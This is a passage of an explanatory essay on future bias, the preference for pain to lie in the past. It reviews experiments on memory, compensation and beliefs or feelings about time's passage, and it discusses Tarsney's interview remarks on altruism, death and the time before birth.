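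In a second experiment, with 89 adults, all the pain was in the past and participants could say they had no preference. Forty-two preferred the remembered hour, 29 preferred the ten forgotten hours and 18 were indifferent. Shardlow and colleagues then asked the 29 how long the forgotten treatment would have to last before they changed their minds. Most switched by 25 hours, but about a quarter wouldn't switch even at 100 hours. Those who never switched, about 8% of the sample, are the clearest candidates for complete indifference to past pain. Others may have been indifferent to it too, since someone who doesn't care about past pain but dislikes gaps in her memory could prefer the remembered hour.

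Memory makes it harder to measure how much people discount the past, but it can't easily explain the effect of choice in the 2020 survey. The captive keeps her memories in both stories. She has also lost count, so 10,100 shocks would hardly leave her with worse memories than 10,000.

Anticipation could work in the opposite direction. If dreading a pain is worse than remembering it, people may prefer the pain to be in the past simply because that means less unpleasantness overall, not because they care about its position in time for its own sake. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* tests this explanation and finds that it accounts for at most some people's preferences some of the time.

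### Is it one bias?

The compensation experiments, in which people award more money for future suffering than for past suffering, once seemed to be good evidence about future bias. Strictly, they measure the temporal value asymmetry, in the narrower sense the term later acquired. Most explanations of future bias, including the one based on practical irrelevance, first explain this asymmetry and then treat the bias as a result of it. In *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, Caruso, Latham and Miller give reasons to doubt that the bias results from the asymmetry. Eugene Caruso had led the original compensation experiments.

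In one of the two experiments, participants imagined that an implanted device would release a drug causing a day of pain or pleasure, and said whether they hoped this had happened two days ago or would happen in two days. In the other, they said how much someone should be paid for five hours of dull data entry, done a month ago or due in a month. Some participants imagined the events in detail beforehand, while others did sums. The researchers found no reliable difference in pay between past and future work, even when people set their own pay, and another team had already failed to reproduce the original finding of a difference. Children as young as four prefer pains to be in the past, but they don't value future events more than past ones until they are nine or ten. It is hard to see how the bias could be a by-product of this asymmetry in value, which is weaker and develops later.

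The bias wasn't overwhelming in these experiments either. Of the people who did sums and then considered their own pain, 51.5% wanted it to be in the past. Caruso and colleagues also cite the 2020 survey as evidence that people consider their future bias justified, though people may not think the same of the asymmetry in value. The survey's results support this claim about future bias when the stakes were equal, but when the stakes were a hundred to one, people were noticeably less willing to call the biased option better than to say they would take it.

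Caruso and colleagues take seriously the philosopher Christoph Hoerl's suggestion that future bias involves more than one phenomenon. People's answers may come partly from valuing future events more and partly from relief, which they feel when something bad is over but not when something good is. This would explain why the bias is usually stronger for pains than for pleasures. It might also explain why giving people control over the past has such uneven effects. For example, a captive who learns that she can prevent a hundred past shocks may come to care more about them but still want most of all to hear that no more are coming.

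## Belief in passing time, and what follows if time does not pass

In the 2020 survey, control over the past reduced people's bias, but much of it remained. Philosophers usually attribute the rest to people's belief that time passes, or to their feeling that it does. Tarsney tested both explanations with Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and Hannah Tierney in two online experiments, which had nearly the same results.

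### What the astronaut discovered

They adapted the story from earlier experiments by Preston Greene and others. The participant is an astronaut in 2090, halfway through a ten-year voyage. The ship's food dispenser produces bland meals, except on one day when it serves her favourite meal or, in another version, the meal she most dislikes. One morning she wakes from a dream about this meal and for a moment can't remember whether she has had it. Participants said whether they would prefer to learn that the meal came yesterday or that it will come tomorrow, or whether they had no preference.

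In *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias*, the astronaut is a physicist who has made a discovery about time. Some participants read that time robustly passes, so that events come closer, become truly present and then recede into the past. Others read that time is static, with every event at a fixed place in space-time and no moment truly present. Both groups then said how likely it was that our universe is like the one in their story.

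The researchers kept 261 of the 694 participants, excluding those who skipped questions or failed a check of their attention and understanding of the story. Of these, 80% were biased towards the future when time passed and 64% when it was static, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = .003). The biased participants also had stronger preferences when time passed, averaging 5.94 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.35 when it was static.

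But people's actual beliefs about time made no detectable difference to their bias. About two-thirds of those who read that time passes thought our universe matched the description, as did about a third of those who read that time is static. If belief in passage causes the bias, people who believed the passage description should have been more biased than those who didn't, and people who believed the static description should have been less biased than those who didn't, but the researchers found no sign of either difference.

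Participants may have taken on the astronaut's beliefs so completely that their own no longer mattered, in which case the experiment would support the belief hypothesis after all. The researchers doubt this because people usually find it hard to set aside their own beliefs when they judge imaginary cases. Their reason is fair, but only 46 people believed the static story, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of real beliefs, which justifies the "probably" in the title.

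The researchers suggest instead that describing events as approaching or receding made readers feel time passing, or made them look forward to the meal or dread it more vividly. Either effect could strengthen the bias.

The static story's wording might also have had the simpler effect of inviting readers to treat yesterday's meal and tomorrow's alike. It describes both in nearly the same terms: each is one day away and always will be. Only 11 of the 131 people who read the passage story had no preference, compared with 26 of the 130 who read the static one.

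### When time only feels as if it passes

*Robust passage phenomenology probably does not explain future-bias* (Latham, Miller, Tarsney and colleagues, 2022) tests the idea about feeling by making the astronaut a psychologist who studies how people experience time. She discovers that, in space, future events feel as though they are moving towards her or, in the other version of the story, that all events feel equally real and fixed. Participants also said how well this described the way things feel to them on Earth. The researchers kept 395 of the 933 participants in their analysis.

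| Experiment | Meal | Future-biased when time passes or feels as if it does | Future-biased when time is static or feels static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist: how time is | Favourite | 81.5% | 64.2% |
| Physicist: how time is | Most disliked | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| Psychologist: how time feels | Favourite | about 85% | about 81% |
| Psychologist: how time feels | Most disliked | about 81% | about 74% |

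This time the gap was small enough to be chance (p = .208). The stories made no significant difference to the strength of people's preferences either, and it didn't matter whether a story matched the way time felt to the participant.

The paper gives the number of people in this comparison as 319, which is almost certainly a misprint for 395. It leaves out the 76 people who were not biased towards the future, and a test of how many people are biased has to include them. The published counts and percentages imply that 189 of 228 people were biased when time felt as if it passed, and 130 of 167 when it felt static. Those figures include all 395 people and reproduce the published test statistic of 1.582, so the error doesn't affect the result. The same is true of the paper's comparison between good and bad meals, where it also gives 319.

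The uneven groups are a more serious concern. Random assignment should have made them roughly equal in size, so the checks probably removed more readers of the static story. The readers of that story who passed may have differed from those who passed after reading the other one.

### Does the feeling have to seem accurate?

The two experiments had similar percentages for the passage stories and differed mostly in the static stories. About 64% of readers were biased when the physicist discovered that time *is* static, compared with 78% when the psychologist discovered only that it *feels* static. Latham and colleagues suggest that words like "feels as though" made readers suspect the feeling was misleading and so ignore it.

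On their account, most people feel time passing and take that feeling to be accurate, which partly explains their bias towards the future. Stories about passing time change little because they describe what readers already feel and believe. The physicist's static story is unusual because it encourages readers both to think of their experience as static and to trust it. Neither the feeling nor the belief would be enough on its own to produce this part of the bias. If this is right, one could reduce the bias either by weakening people's feeling that time passes or by persuading them that the feeling is an illusion.

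The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and there may be nothing to explain. The gap between the stories was 16 percentage points in one experiment and 5 in the other, and with groups of this size, the difference between those gaps could be due to chance. The explanation also fits poorly with the physicist experiment. It implies that someone who feels time passing but thinks our universe is static should be less biased, because she doesn't take the feeling to be accurate. Yet people's actual beliefs made no detectable difference. Latham and colleagues could reply that participants were answering as the astronaut, but they rejected that reply when it would have saved the simpler belief hypothesis.

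The researchers worry most that a story may not change how time feels. If everyone feels time passing at every waking moment, reading a paragraph about space-time won't stop that feeling, any more than asking people to imagine a new colour will make them see one. Psychologists have no established way to measure the feeling, so the researchers couldn't check whether they had altered it. They answer that very similar wording had made a difference in the physicist experiment. They also say that people who found the static story true to their experience were significantly less biased, but the tests they report don't show this.

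The stories also combine the feeling that events are moving towards us with the feeling that we are moving towards them, though the two may be distinct. In *Moving ego versus moving time*, Baron, Everett, Latham, Miller, Tierney and colleagues (2023) tried to separate them using two animations and a still picture. In one animation an event approaches a stationary person and then recedes, and in the other the person moves past the event. The event was three days of intense pleasure or pain, a side effect of a pill that prevents a fatal disease.

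In one experiment, 225 people picked the picture closest to how they believed the universe is, then the one closest to how it seems to them. Neither choice predicted whether they were future-biased. In a larger experiment, 692 people each saw one picture before stating their preferences. The bias appeared in 54% of those who saw the still picture, 55% of those who saw the moving person and 50% of those who saw the moving event. These differences weren't significant, and the lower rate for the moving event is the opposite of what we would expect if a sense of passing time caused the bias.

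The earlier worry still partly applies to the animations, since watching one may not change how time feels either. But the people who chose between the pictures were reporting their own experience, and what they reported still didn't predict their bias.

### If the feeling is an illusion

Latham and colleagues offer B-theorists, who deny that time passes, a new argument against future bias. If time doesn't pass, people who experience it as static are experiencing it more accurately than people who experience it as passing. A preference based on an inaccurate experience is usually more open to criticism than one based on an accurate experience. Trusting an experience of time as static seems to make people less biased, while trusting an experience of passage doesn't. So a future-biased preference that comes from feeling time pass is more open to criticism than a neutral one that comes from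 feeling time as static.

The conclusion covers only preferences with those origins, so it doesn't support neutrality held for a silly reason or count against a bias that has another source. Many people's bias may have another source, since most participants were still biased after reading that time is static. The premise about what reduces the bias is also an untested suggestion from the two experiments. For people who think the bias is irrational, Latham and colleagues mention possible remedies, such as describing time in less dynamic language or meditating.

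The argument also assumes that a preference with a bad origin is a bad preference. *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage* gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose you hallucinate a delicious apple on the way to work and, as a result, choose an apple over a banana at lunch. Most people wouldn't call your choice irrational, because they think of food preferences as a matter of taste. It would be different if you avoided apples because you believed, for no good reason, that eating them attracts meteors. On this view, future bias could be criticized when it rests on an irrational belief, but it wouldn't need a justification just because an illusion had caused it.

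### Is it a matter of taste?

When Robert Wiblin interviewed Tarsney for 80,000 Hours in 2021, he raised the comparison with taste. Tarsney called it plausible but gave two replies. One is that the bias seems to extend to other people. Many of us would feel better if a partner's painful operation had been yesterday rather than today, and our own taste is a poor reason to want someone else's pain at one time rather than another. The evidence that the bias extends to others is mixed. In the compensation experiments, people favoured the future only in their own case, but when Greene and colleagues asked directly about preferences, most people were biased on behalf of others too.

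A defender of the taste view can answer this, at least when the other person shares the bias. If my partner would rather have the operation behind her, I can want that for her sake, just as I can hope she gets the flavour of ice cream she likes. This answer doesn't work for someone who is neutral between her own past and future pain, or who would have preferred the shorter operation.

Tarsney's other reply is that preferences might be irrational if they commit people to choices that are certain to leave them worse off, as future bias can when people are also averse to risk. Caruso and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by David Braddon-Mitchell, Latham and Miller in which about a quarter of people were both risk-averse and future-biased, and made a series of choices that left them worse off at some time and better off at none. This evidence from actual choices makes the problem harder to dismiss,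 though one could still blame the aversion to risk.

### Would real passage justify it?

People who want to defend future bias as more than a matter of taste often appeal to the passage of time. David Cockburn argued that if people believed past, present and future events were equally real, they would be rationally required to care about them equally. He took the apparent rationality of the bias as a reason to think that time does pass, much as Arthur Prior had argued from the relief people feel when an unpleasant experience is over.

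Gal Yehezkel objects that the passage of time gives us no reason to care more about future experiences than past ones. To say that future events are moving closer to reality means only that they will be closer to the present in the future. That is a truism, and so is the matching claim that past events were closer to the present in the past. Neither truism explains why someone should care more about tomorrow's pain than yesterday's.

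An A-theorist, who thinks that time really passes, can say that Yehezkel has left out what makes the present special. But she then has to explain why a pain that is going to be present matters more than one that has been present. Ordinary intuitions about what is real don't help her. In *Toward an Account of Intuitive Time*, a survey of how people think about time, 91% of respondents agreed that things in the past are real, but only 67% said this of things in the future. Tarsney says in the interview that people care more about the future even though many of them find the past more real.

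Baron and colleagues also argue that even if the passage of time could justify future bias, it justifies someone's bias only if the bias responds to it. A dog in the room doesn't justify your belief that there is one if the belief has nothing to do with the dog. They found no connection between people's bias and what those people believe or feel about time, and conclude that there is no evidence that the bias responds to time's passage in the way needed to justify it.

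Olley Pearson, who also defends the bias, thinks the passage of time itself can justify it, independently of our beliefs. No experiment can rule that out, because none can compare people for whom time passes with people for whom it doesn't. But if our beliefs don't connect the bias to the passage of time, Pearson needs to explain what does. Otherwise, we seem to have the right attitude only by luck.

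### The dead and their goals

If neither the passage of time nor causation can justify the bias, neutrality may have consequences beyond pain and pleasure. In the interview, Tarsney mentions two, one for altruism and one for our attitude to death. The first is that we might owe something to the unfinished projects of people who have died. Wiblin points out that nothing we do now can change what those people experienced, so to care about their goals, we have to think it is good to fulfil a wish even when the person who had it will never know.

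One could therefore discount past experiences but not past goals. Tarsney finds this hard to reconcile with the defence based on the passage of time. If past pains matter less because the past is "dead and gone", past goals should matter less for the same reason. The taste view avoids this problem because a taste can be about experiences only.

Neutrality changes less for altruists who care *only* about experiences. If we can't affect past suffering, it adds the same amount to the total whatever we do, so an altruist who wants the best effects on average will make the same choices whether or not she counts it. Tarsney describes a view he calls "not completely counterintuitive", on which such altruists should try to improve the future rather than the whole of history. The difference between these aims would matter only in unusual cases, such as one with a time machine.

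### Death and the time before birth

Tarsney's other example goes back to Epicurus and Lucretius. People fear death because it will end their experiences, but they rarely mind that they had no experiences before they were born. Someone who learns she will die in five years may be very upset, while a five-year-old isn't upset that she didn't exist five years ago. Tarsney says that if there is no fundamental difference between past and future, perhaps we should be as calm about our mortality as we are about not having always existed.

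Tarsney doesn't hold this view firmly. He calls the argument "reasonably compelling", but says of the attitude it recommends, "I'm not sure if I can get myself into the headspace". He thinks others may manage it better.

Wiblin makes the best objection in the interview, replying that it *is* terrible that he didn't exist earlier, and that he should have been born a billion years ago and lived through all of it. He says he doesn't dwell on this because going to the gym can help him live longer but can't make him be born earlier. Tarsney concedes that one could draw this conclusion too. Neutrality requires us to treat our nonexistence before birth and after death alike, and we can do that by regretting both as easily as by accepting both.

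Neutrality also wouldn't make an early death less bad. A woman who dies at forty instead of eighty misses forty years of experiences, and those years have the same value whether they are past or future. Neutrality instead offers comfort to someone near the end of a long and happy life, because she can count all the good in that life. If she were indifferent to the past, she could count only the little that remained.
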